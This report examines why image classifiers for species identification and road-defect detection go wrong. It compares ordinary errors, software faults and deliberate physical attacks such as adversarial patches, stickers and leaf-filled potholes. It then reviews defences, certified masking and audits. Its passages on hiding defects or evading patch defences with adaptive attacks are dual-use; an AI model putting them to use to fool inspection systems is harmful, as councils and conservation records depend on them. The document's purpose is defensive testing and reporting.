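In May 2026, a camera trap in northern Colombia photographed a small marsupial, *Metachirus myosuros*. A general-purpose AI model identified it as *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a relative of the raccoon whose known range doesn't include Colombia. The model had the location and a description of the animal's movement and appearance. *New study maps where AI species identification fails* (Kyoseva, 2026) reports that an expert confirmed the animal was *M. myosuros*.

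The case led Gustavo Paez Salamanca to test OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, on 10,000 iNaturalist photographs of vertebrates recorded in Colombia. He used 2,000 each of amphibians, birds, fishes, mammals and reptiles. He told the model only that the animal was seen in Colombia and required it to name a family, genus and species every time. It got the species right in 9.5% of the photographs. Its accuracy was about 17–19% for mammals and reptiles and under 5% for each of the other groups.

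These conditions were harsh because the model could not decline to answer and a correct family or genus didn't count towards the 9.5%. Some wrong answers may also have been outdated names. In the same fieldwork, AI used an older name that still circulates online for a porcupine that zoologists recognised as a separate species only in 2025. A user who let the model say "some kind of opossum" would probably get a more reliable answer, though a less useful one for a species record.

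Kyoseva reports that the model generally did better on species with more public photographs and worse on recently described ones, and that other AI systems showed similar patterns. The error rate without an attack therefore depends heavily on the species, and a model like this may fail to recognise a rare amphibian even when nobody has interfered.

Checking each answer against a range map can catch some of these errors, and would have flagged the marsupial's wrong name. The check would be less useful against an attacker who chose a common local species as the false label.

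### Mushroom poisonings in France

In autumn 2026, French news reports blamed identification apps for a wave of mushroom poisonings. The poison centre in Bordeaux recorded 211 cases in the Nouvelle-Aquitaine region in October, up from 74 a year earlier (Leduc, 2026, *Cueillette de champignons*). Leduc's headline blames AI, but the article doesn't say how many of the 211 people had used an app.

The national health and food safety agency, ANSES, is more cautious. Service-Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026), a government notice based on the agency's advice, reports nearly 500 poisonings in September and more than 200 in the first part of October. It says poison centres found that wrong identifications by apps had contributed to the confusion "in some cases", and it tells people not to eat mushrooms that only an app has identified. Yang's *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*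 (2026) likewise says French specialists "suspect" AI played a part in the increase.

The number of poisonings also varies greatly from year to year because mushroom growth depends on the weather. ANSES's *Surveillance saisonnière des intoxications accidentelles par des champignons en France métropolitaine* (2023) gives the national figures for earlier seasons.

| Year | September | October | July to December |
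|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 38 | 271 | 607 |
| 2017 | 493 | 529 | 1,386 |
| 2018 | 221 | 293 | 1,125 |
| 2019 | 124 | 1,157 | 2,025 |
| 2020 | 195 | 764 | 1,365 |
| 2021 | 132 | 603 | 1,340 |
| 2022 | 380 | 1,018 | 1,923 |

October cases almost quadrupled between 2018 and 2019, a larger jump than the one in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, and September 2017 was about as bad as September 2026. A good mushroom season could therefore explain much of the recent increase.

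The same report has the best data on apps, though they are now four years old. Thirty of the people poisoned in 2022 had used an app, up from six in 2021. Those 30 people had shared 19 meals, out of the 660 for which the poison centres knew whether and how anyone had identified the mushrooms. Experts could compare the app's answer with their own for three of the 19 meals, and in two of them the app had mistaken a poisonous species for an edible one. ANSES did not link either of the season's two deaths to an app. App use has presumably grown since then, so the share of poisonings that involve an app could be much higher in 2026.

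More calls to poison centres could also mean more recorded cases. *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?* (Korvaul, 2026) reports increases of up to 140% and names AI as the cause. *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that thousands of people have called since the summer because an AI answer worried them. In 2022, the agency counted only people with symptoms. If it still does, its count would exclude most of these callers, but someone with a mild stomach ache may now be more likely to call.

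Even a reliable count of poisoned app users wouldn't give the apps' error rate, because nobody knows how many people used one and ate safely. Still, there are good reasons to expect errors. Common (2026), in *The Best Fungi Identificaton Apps*, points out that identification can depend on spore colour, how the gills attach to the stem, or whether the flesh changes colour when bruised. A single photograph from above may show none of these features, in which case improving the model wouldn't recover them.

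### Wet roads and unfamiliar cameras

Models that classify road-camera pictures also perform worse in new places. In *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning*, Sutter, Sulia and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 22,000 pictures from 45 roadside cameras in New York State. The model classifies road conditions as dry, wet, snow, severe snow or poor visibility, and doesn't look for defects.

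The image model was right 80.8% of the time when every camera contributed to both the training and the test pictures. Accuracy fell to 69.1% when the model was tested only on cameras it had never seen. Adding weather forecasts raised these figures to 86.8% and 80.7%, so the forecasts helped more on unseen cameras. The final version, which combines several models, reached 81.5% on unseen cameras.

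A supplier that tested its software on new pictures from familiar streets could therefore overstate how well it would work in another town. It might also underestimate the value of varied training pictures. In tests by Sutter and colleagues, halving the number of cameras lowered performance by 3.2 percentage points at unseen cameras, but by only 0.1 when the same cameras appeared in training and testing.

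The table gives the percentage of pictures in each class that the model labelled correctly at unseen cameras.

| State of the road | Image only | Final model | Common wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 65.8 | 90.1 | Wet |
| Wet | 70.6 | 75.9 | Dry, snow |
| Snow | 59.8 | 77.1 | Wet, severe snow |
| Severe snow | 77.2 | 81.5 | Snow |
| Poor visibility | 75.0 | 76.8 | Wet, severe snow, dry |

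The model misjudged a third of the dry roads when it had only the image to work from. Dry tarmac can look as dark and shiny as wet tarmac in some light. A pothole detector may similarly mistake a patch of water for a pothole, or a water-filled pothole for a puddle. The New York study can't show how often that happens, but it gives a clear reason to include water in tests. Water is also cheap, leaves no trace once it dries, and can be used without knowledge of the model.

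### Cracks, joints and foreign roads

The SDNET2018 crack collection deliberately includes shadows, rough surfaces, holes, edges and debris. Kamada, Iwasaki and Ichimura (2020), in *An Adaptive Structural Learning of Deep Belief Network for Image-based Crack Detection*, trained a classifier on it and examined the mistakes. The classifier missed cracks in 10 of 239 pictures of cracked pavement and reported cracks in 75 of 2,195 pictures of sound pavement. The missed cracks tended to be faint, and the false reports tended to involve irregular surfaces. The researchers didn't count errors separately for shadows or debris, so the study can't show which of these an attacker should imitate.

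Because most of a road is sound, even these low error rates can produce more false reports than true ones. If 100 of 10,000 pictures showed a crack, the same classifier would find about 96 of them and report cracks in about 340 pictures that had none. An attacker who added a few false cracks would hardly change the inspectors' workload.

Engineers then looked at the misclassified pictures and concluded that the classifier had been right about roughly half of them, because their labels were wrong. Kamada and colleagues call such pictures adversarial examples, although nobody had tried to deceive the classifier. The wrong labels also cast doubt on their best scores. If half of the 214 errors in the test set were labelling mistakes, a perfect inspector would disagree with at least 107 of the 6,273 labels and score no more than 98.3%. After a further adjustment that corrected its errors, the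 classifier scored between 99.4% and 99.7%, so it must have reproduced some of the wrong labels.

Part of the disagreement may reflect differences between national standards. The pictures come from Utah, but the engineers applied a Japanese standard, in which the width that makes a crack worth repairing depends on the surroundings. A model trained to one country's standard could seem to miss cracks in another country only because the standards differ.

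Joints cause a similar problem. Like the edges of repaired patches, they are long, straight, dark lines, and a detector has to learn from its examples which lines matter. The lines that matter may also differ between countries. The Japanese guidebook behind the usual road-damage codes gives cracks along construction joints their own codes, D01 and D11, but the 2020 competition that Vishwakarma and Vennelakanti entered scored only four other kinds of damage.

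The competition used roads in Japan, India and the Czech Republic, and Vishwakarma and Vennelakanti reached an F1 score of about 0.54, so errors were common even without an attack. They also tried to remove everything except the road from each picture, using a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The model worked fairly well in Japan and the Czech Republic but had trouble separating gravel and muddy roads in India from their surroundings. Removing the background lowered the overall F1 score slightly, from 0.495 to 0.487. The segmentation model was not used to detect potholes, but any damage on the parts of the road it removed would have been lost.

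Training a separate detector for each country raised the score only from 0.517 to 0.525. But the single detector had also trained on data from all three countries, so the small gain doesn't show that country matters little. To measure the effect of an unfamiliar country, researchers would have to leave one out of the training data and test on it.

### A cropping fault on iNaturalist

Some errors come from the software around the model. Members of iNaturalist noticed the site's iPhone app suggesting strange lists of species for their photographs. According to a post in the forum discussion *iNat AI bizarre misidentifications/suggestions*, two people found a bug in how the app resized and cropped small images before passing them to the model. The post said the bug could explain the odd suggestions and that the team was working on a fix.

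If the model receives only a corner of a clear photograph, or a badly stretched version, it may return an absurd name. The user still sees the original picture on the screen, so the error looks just like one caused by a bad model or a successful attack. The early version of Trap Tracker RT that opened half-uploaded files had the same kind of fault.

An attacker could also exploit faults of this kind. If small images reliably produce wrong answers, anyone could cause an error by submitting one. Unlike most optimised patterns, this would work on every affected phone until a developer fixes the bug.

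### Telling an attack from a fault

A log that records only labels and confidence scores isn't enough to tell distribution shift, a software fault and a deliberate attack apart, since all three appear as wrong answers or missing detections. No published method seems to exist for separating them in road-defect or species-identification systems. The following comparison is an inference from how each cause works.

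| Evidence | Distribution shift | Software fault | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the errors | A new season, site or camera | An update or a change of settings | A particular date, perhaps just before a survey |
| Pictures affected | Similar scenes, wherever they are | Pictures with the same size, format or app version | A few objects or one camera |
| Saved original, run through corrected software | Usually still wrong | Usually right | Usually still wrong |
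| Visit to the site | Ordinary leaves, water or new growth | Nothing unusual | Possibly a pattern, a sticker or a moved camera |

Rerunning the saved picture is the quickest of these checks, but it works only if the organisation keeps the original file. It should also keep the resized version that the model received, the version numbers of the model and the app, and the scores. If the original looks normal and the resized version is missing half the animal, the cause is almost certainly a fault. If both look normal, someone can photograph the object again from another angle or with another camera. An error that occurs with only one camera suggests a problem with that camera's lens, settings or electronics.

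None of this evidence is conclusive by itself. Dirt on a lens can have the same effect as an adversarial sticker, and projected light leaves nothing for a visitor to find. Automatic checks for a blocked view also produce false alarms. Sutter and colleagues trained a second model to recognise obstructed cameras. It caught 88.4% of the obstructed pictures but wrongly flagged 1.7% of some 21,650 normal ones, or about 370. There were only 164 obstructed pictures, so if the model had checked all of these pictures together, roughly seven in ten of its warnings would have been false.

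Attacks are also likely to be much rarer than ordinary errors, which makes even a good clue weak. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of an attack after the clue = odds before × P(clue | attack) / P(clue | ordinary error)

Suppose that attacks caused 5 of a council's 10,000 missed potholes, and that investigators find a clue, such as an odd mark on the road, at 80% of attacked potholes and 1% of the others. They would find it at 4 attacked potholes and about 100 ordinary ones, so a pothole with the clue would have only a 4% chance of having been attacked. Finding a second, independent clue of the same strength there would raise the chance to about 76%.

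Patterns across many cases can be more informative. Suppose inspectors check failed repairs by hand and find that the detector missed 10% of them overall, but 40 of one contractor's 200. Chance alone would produce about 20, give or take 4, so something is different about that contractor's repairs. The cause could be tampering, or a darker asphalt that was rare in the training data. To help distinguish the two, inspectors could compare the contractor's repairs with other firms' repairs in the same asphalt, and check whether the misses cluster around survey dates.

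An attack is hardest to distinguish from a natural error when it uses ordinary things, like the leaves and snow in the simulated tests. A pothole full of leaves looks the same to the camera whether the wind or a person put them there, so the model makes the same mistake and no analysis of the picture could reveal the cause. An investigator would need evidence that a person was involved, such as a witness, footage from another camera, or leaves that keep appearing in the same pothole from a kind of tree that doesn't grow nearby.

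## Tests of defences

Developers usually test a classifier's robustness with digital attacks, and most published tests don't cover stickers, leaves or projected light. A council or conservation group that sees a good score might wrongly assume that it covers these physical attacks too.

### Budgets and patches

A typical digital test lets every colour value in a 224 by 224 image change by up to 8/255. To measure the total change, researchers often use the Euclidean distance: they square the change in each value, add the squares and take the square root. If all 150,528 values change by the full budget, the distance is

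8/255 × √150,528 ≈ 12.2

A patch that covers 2% of the same image contains about 3,011 values, and each can change by up to 1:

1 × √3,011 ≈ 54.9

The patch can therefore change the image about four and a half times as much in total, and can change a single value by about 32 times the budget. A proof that no change within 8/255 can alter the label doesn't apply to such a patch, and a proof about patches doesn't apply to a faint change spread over the whole image.

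Randomised smoothing is a defence with a guarantee of its own. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that no change with a Euclidean size below R can alter the result:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of how often noisy copies get the most common label, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same label, p can be no higher than about 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, which makes R about 2.5σ. With σ = 1, which is enough noise to obscure most of the picture, the guarantee covers only changes of up to about 2.5.

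### Glasses, stickers and occlusion training

A defence can help outside the range of its guarantee. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested this for adversarial training with PGD and for randomised smoothing. They simulated the attacks on stored images and didn't print anything.

One attack used a pattern designed to fool a face classifier, printed on glasses frames that covered 6.5% of the picture. Without a defence, the classifier, which chose among ten people, was right on 98.94% of unaltered test images. With the best version of standard adversarial training, it recognised fewer than 40% of faces when the attack was strong and fewer than 70% when there was no attack. With smoothing, accuracy was below 20% even against fairly weak attacks, and often close to zero.

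Both defences did much better against the digital attacks they were designed for. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, the undefended classifier misidentified every face, while a version trained on gradually larger budgets identified 73.62% correctly. Against changes with a Euclidean size of 3, smoothing raised accuracy from 3.19% to 82.98%. A supplier could accurately report either result even if the glasses would still fool the system.

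The researchers also simulated the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues on 40 stop signs. Against the stronger attacks, the best adversarially trained classifier classified fewer than half of the signs correctly, and smoothing got slightly over 60% right.

Wu and colleagues then trained classifiers on images containing a harmful rectangle. For each training image, their program finds the position where a grey rectangle most disrupts classification, runs PGD on the pixels inside it, and trains the classifier to give the correct label anyway. This raised accuracy on the stickered stop signs to over 90%, and the classifier still recognised every unaltered stop sign. On the full set of 16 signs, its accuracy was about 95%, compared with 98.69% for the ordinary classifier. The face classifier trained this way stayed accurate even when a patch covered 20% of the image.

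The training rectangles were shaped differently from the glasses and the stop sign stickers, so the benefit carried over to other shapes. But 40 signs are a small sample. For example, 36 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 76% to 97%.

Wu and colleagues argue that real stickers would be weaker than their simulated ones because a real sticker has to work from many viewpoints. But a real camera also adds noise, which can help the attacker. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches alone cut the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-18, from 76.08% to 29.78%, and patches combined with ordinary image noise did more damage.

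Later work used the same rectangle attack on other images. *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022) reports that adversarially trained classifiers got 87.48% right on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and 60.25% on the harder TinyImageNet. *IPG* (2025) applies patch training to object detectors and then designs new patches against the retrained model, which is important because a real attacker could do the same.

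Training on rectangles might also help a pothole detector cope with leaves, since both hide part of the object. The main drawback is computing time. Wu and colleagues ran 30 or 50 PGD steps for each face picture, besides searching for where to place the rectangle.

### Finding and removing patches

Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and adds a program that looks for a patch in the picture, blanks out or repaints that area, and passes the result to the detector. Some of these programs use a second network trained on examples of patches. Others look for signs of a patch, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, or use a generative model to find areas that don't resemble normal pictures.

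In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine of these programs and two defences with guarantees. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, and pasted these into 94,000 images. The main test used patches that hide people from detectors. The table shows the detectors' average precision in finding people when used with six of the programs.

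| Defence | How it finds patches | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74 | – |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| SAC | Network trained to outline patches | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| NAPGuard | Network trained to detect patches | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| PAD | General segmentation model | 76.12 | 40.99 |
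| NutNet | Model of normal images | 76.53 | 55.79 |

The worst score, for the most harmful combination of patch and detector, matters more for security than the average because an attacker can choose the patch. NutNet processed each image in 71 milliseconds, while PAD took about 30 seconds, which would be impractical for a survey that produces thousands of frames an hour.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. A buyer should therefore judge a defence by how many people or potholes the system still detects under attack, rather than by how many patches it finds.

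Zheng and colleagues found that the defences gave little help against natural-looking patches. Against one such attack, SAC left the score unchanged at about 73, and NutNet raised it by only 7 points. These patches were harder to remove than those of T-SEA, a stronger attack with a conspicuous pattern, but they did little damage in the first place. With NutNet, the final score was 80.5 under the natural-looking attack and 68.0 under T-SEA.

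The researchers also printed 30 patches and photographed them from 3, 6 and 9 metres in different light. The attacks weakened with distance and in brighter light. Defences that had worked on stored images generally worked here too, except that PAD often misidentified people as patches and removed them from the images. The test had 540 frames, or 18 per patch, too few to try each patch at every combination of distance, angle and light.

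A similar mistake could be serious on roads. In an image, a pothole appears as a small, irregular area that differs from its surroundings, and a crack appears as an abrupt change between neighbouring pixels. A program like LGS might smooth away a crack that the detector is supposed to find, so a road authority would have to test it on ordinary damage before using it.

### Attackers who know about the defence

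An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. As with the CLIP defences described earlier, a defence that scores well against an attacker unaware of it may do worse against an adaptive attack. Zheng and colleagues designed adaptive attacks that easily defeated SAC. LGS was also vulnerable, because an attacker can make a smoother patch without the abrupt changes that LGS detects. PAD resisted the attacks well, and DIFFender, which uses a generative model with random steps, was harder to evade than NutNet.

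The researchers attribute PAD's resistance to its large segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to calculate. This is weak protection because some attacks need only the system's outputs. Zmask and another program, Jedi, also resisted, but for a better reason. They target features that patches seem to need, so removing those features makes a patch less effective.

Zheng and colleagues retrained three of the programs on their new collection of patches and report a mean gain of 15.09 points. Each program was tested against seven attacks, and the 21 gains range from 2.7 to 67.1, with a median of 8.0. The largest gain came from SAC, which scored 4.17 against one attack before retraining and 71.29 afterwards. Without that result, the mean would be 12.5.

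Two of the seven attacks were not in the retraining data, but the programs also improved against these, by 28.7 points on average. Their scores had started much lower, though, and one program still scored only 22.36 against one attack. The tests used existing patches, so they don't show whether someone could design new patches to evade the retrained programs.

### Guarantees from masking

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for certain images, no patch of a given size can change the classifier's answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) shows how to add such a guarantee to any image classifier.

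Suppose a photograph of a foxglove contains a patch that makes the classifier label it a nettle. The program makes 36 copies of the photograph and masks a different square in each. The squares overlap so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. For a patch 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, each mask must be 64 pixels wide.

If all 36 copies get the same label, the program returns it. If the labels differ, the program takes each copy with a minority label and adds a second mask in every possible position. If the first mask covered the patch, the picture is already clean, so the second mask should leave the label as "foxglove". If the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks will cover it and change the label back to "foxglove", which shows that the minority label was wrong. The program returns a minority label if it stays the same under every second mask, and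 otherwise returns the majority label.

The proof requires the classifier to label the unattacked photograph correctly under all 666 pairs of masks, including pairs with both masks in the same place. If it does, a patch can't change the final label. One copy in the first round always has the patch covered and is labelled correctly, so the copies can't all agree on a wrong label. The second round always rejects a wrong minority label and accepts a correct one.

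Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied the method to German traffic signs. The table combines their results with those of Xiang and colleagues.

| Images | Patches covered by the guarantee | Accuracy without attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
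|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, 102 kinds | One square, 2% of image | 99.6 | 98.0 |
| ImageNet | One square, 2% | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| ImageNet, 500 images | Two squares, 1% each | 83.8 | 45.8 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary training | One square, 2.4% | 96.1 | 4.8 |
| Traffic signs, training with masks | One square, 2.4% | 93.7 | 60.0 |

The flower result is the closest to species identification and is very good. The flowers usually fill much of the picture, so plenty of the flower remains visible behind two masks. The result also depends on the classifier, since a ResNet without special training reached only 61.0%.

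Traffic signs differ mainly in a small symbol at the centre, so a single mask can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 limit from an 80. With ordinary training, the smaller of the two networks that Saxena and colleagues tested had no certified speed-limit images. In tests with digital patches, the defence slightly lowered the ResNet's accuracy, from 76.6% to 74.6%. Training on masked signs raised the defended accuracy to 85.7%. These patches targeted the undefended classifier, so an adaptive attack might lower accuracy further on images without a certificate.

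Potholes would probably be harder still. If 36 masks were used to protect a 640-pixel road picture against a 2% patch, each mask would have to be about 180 pixels wide. With the camera geometry described earlier, a pothole one metre across would appear about 111 pixels wide at 5 metres, so a single mask could cover it, and the classifier would have to report a pothole that was hidden. A long crack, or an animal that fills its cropped picture, would suit this defence better.

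The guarantee also requires the defender to estimate the maximum size, shape and number of patches in advance, and it no longer holds if a patch is larger than estimated. It does not cover scattered leaves, a film over the lens or coloured stripes from interference. The full set of masks took about 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics card. A faster version took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 44.3%.

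*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses only one round of masks and reports up to 13.4 percentage points more certified accuracy. Exactly k masks completely cover each possible patch, and when the labels for the masked images disagree, the program returns a label that appears exactly k times. If another mask covered most of the patch, the correct label could appear k + 1 times, and the program would fall back on the majority label, which might be wrong. The guarantee is weaker than it seems unless the certification step excludes such cases.

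Certified accuracy describes a labelled test set, not the photograph a user has just submitted. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that the usual masking test can never certify an image whose label a patch has already changed. Their method uses up to four masks at once to distinguish clean images from patched ones. It reached 35.1% on ImageNet for patches 16 pixels wide, and this result covers images that already contain a patch.

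### Tests on driving software

Much of the earlier evidence about attacks on roads comes from lane keeping and sign reading. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues tested defences on OpenPilot's model for estimating the distance to the car ahead. They added patterns to the area around that car in recorded video. The table shows the average error in metres under Auto-PGD, an improved form of PGD. A positive error means the model overestimates the distance.

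| Defence | Car within 20 m | Car 60–80 m away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 2.20 |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | 5.04 | −21.25 |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 5.84 | 1.47 |
| Repair with a diffusion model | 4.98 | −3.77 |

Most of the benefit was at close range, where the attack was also most dangerous. Random changes to the picture made distant cars seem more than 20 metres too close. The diffusion model, a type of image generator, took one or two seconds per picture, which is too slow for a moving car but acceptable for a road survey processed overnight.

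Training on a mixture of attacks looks best in the table, but it produced an error of −43.04 metres for distant cars when the video contained only random noise, compared with 0.14 metres without that training. The other errors for distant cars were under two metres, so this one may be a fluke or a mistake, but a developer would need to investigate it before using the model.

The researchers also trained YOLOv8 to resist attacks on stop signs. Under a simulated version of the sticker attack, the original detector's average precision was 88.97%. It was 87.83% after training on FGSM images and 85.61% after training on Auto-PGD images, although the FGSM-trained detector found slightly more of the signs. Training on the sticker attack reduced average precision under FGSM by much more, from 72.65% to 40.78%. Each result comes from a single set of images made in advance, so none shows how the retrained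 detectors would cope with an attack designed for them.

### Checks outside the model

An organisation can also check the model's answer against evidence that is harder for an attacker to alter. The studies above didn't test such checks on road or species systems, so any estimate of their value relies on related results.

The simplest check for roads is to survey them more than once. As the calculations for repeated frames showed, this makes hiding a defect harder only if the software keeps old detections. A second survey doubles the driving, but cameras on rubbish trucks, like those in Dallas, already pass the same streets regularly. The passes should be days apart so that conditions change between them.

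A second viewpoint may help because many patterns work only from some angles. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with printed patterns, detection scores with defences were 30–50% lower within 30 degrees of straight ahead than at other angles. A road vehicle could carry a second, rear-facing camera, but it would need the extra equipment and software to match the views. A species app could ask for another photograph, which might also show the gills or stem of a mushroom. Some users would give up, and someone making a false record could fake both pictures.

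Depth sensors, like the LiDAR used in Atlanta, should show that a painted pothole is flat. They would be less useful against a hole filled to the surface with leaves or gravel, and fine cracks have little depth to measure. LiDAR also costs much more than an ordinary camera.

Vibration sensors are cheap, and most phones contain one. They could confirm some potholes, even leaf-filled ones, because a wheel that drops in still jolts the car. But a smooth ride wouldn't show that the road was sound, because the wheels can miss a pothole. If a pothole 40 centimetres wide lay at a random position across a 3.5-metre lane, and each tyre were 20 centimetres wide, one of the two tyres on an axle would hit it on only about a third of passes. Drivers also try to avoid potholes.

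A second classifier is another possible check. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that a patch designed for one segmentation model lowered its score from 0.90 to 0.79 but barely affected the others. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) found that patches against pedestrian detection did transfer between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN. An organisation would therefore have to test whether its two models fail on the same pictures. Running both roughly doubles the computation.

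A defence that adds a second source of evidence needs a rule for when the two sources disagree. For example, two independent systems might each find 80% of potholes and each wrongly report one on 2% of sound road sections.

| Rule | Potholes found | False reports on sound sections |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a report from either system | 96% | 3.96% |
| Accept only if both systems agree | 64% | 0.04% |

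Accepting a report from either system makes hiding attacks harder but appearing attacks easier, and requiring both systems to agree does the reverse. Sending disagreements to an inspector avoids that choice but takes staff time, because the systems in this example would disagree on 32% of the potholes and 3.92% of the sound sections.

For species, location and season can provide the second source. Suppose the image alone favours a species from another continent over a common local one by nine to one, but the common species appears 1,000 times as often in local records. Multiplying the odds gives 9 × 1/1,000 = 0.009, so the common species is far more likely. The New York road-condition study indirectly supports using such information, since weather forecasts improved its results most at unfamiliar cameras.

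The same calculation would reject a genuine first sighting of an invasive insect, which might be the most valuable record of the year. Sending an unlikely record to an expert is safer than changing its label automatically. The check also fails if the user falsifies the location.

The human audits of random frames suggested earlier for finding general failures need not take long. If inspectors check 3,000 random frames in which the classifier detected nothing and find no defects, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of such frames contain one. At ten seconds a frame, this takes just over eight hours.

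To find deliberately hidden defects, inspectors should focus on places where somebody could gain from a missed one. If a contractor hides 10 bad repairs among 200, inspectors who visit 40 at random have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one. At 15 minutes a visit, the audit would take ten hours. The contractor must not know which sites will be visited, and the inspectors have to examine the road itself, because a photograph may show the same leaves that misled the software.

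### What a robustness report should contain

Attack success rate can mislead because it can include errors the model would have made without the attack. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong. The survey also lists more specific measures for detectors, including the disappearance rate (the share of objects that the detector misses after an attack) and the increase in false detections. A report should give both, along with the error rates without an attack.

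The most useful details differ between roads and species.

| Information | Road-defect system | Species system |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | Missed and false defects on roads absent from the training data | Errors for each species at sites absent from the training data |
| What counts as a trial | A complete pass by the vehicle | An animal's visit, or one submitted photograph |
| Hiding attack | Potholes that never reach the record | Animals that trigger no alert, including those lost through low confidence |
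| Appearing attack | False defects that reach an inspector or crew | False records that pass the location check and any review |
| Conditions | Speed, distance, wet roads, low sun | Distance, pose, daylight and infrared light at night |
| Comparison | Plain sheet or randomly placed leaves covering the same area | Plain object of the same size, or a randomly placed branch |

A report on a defence test should identify the exact version of the whole system, including how it resizes pictures, what confidence it requires and how it combines frames. For each attack, it should state what the attacker could touch, what they knew about the model and the defence, and whether the test was digital or physical. It must also give a separate result for adaptive attacks, whether the defence removes patches or only raises an alarm, as the shape-counting check for infrared patterns does.

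A supplier that reports certified accuracy should state the size, shape and number of patches that the guarantee covers, and compare the masks with the smallest defect or animal that the system must detect. For every defence, the supplier should also report accuracy on normal pictures, processing time, the number of independent trials, and both average and worst-case results.

The main result of a test can be reported in a few sentences, as this invented example shows. A team drives past 60 potholes three times, once with a printed patch beside each, once with a plain sheet of the same size and once with neither. The patch was designed with full knowledge of the detector and its defence. The system misses 21 potholes with the patch, 12 with the plain sheet and 9 with neither. The patch therefore accounts for 12 extra misses, 9 of which are due to its pattern.
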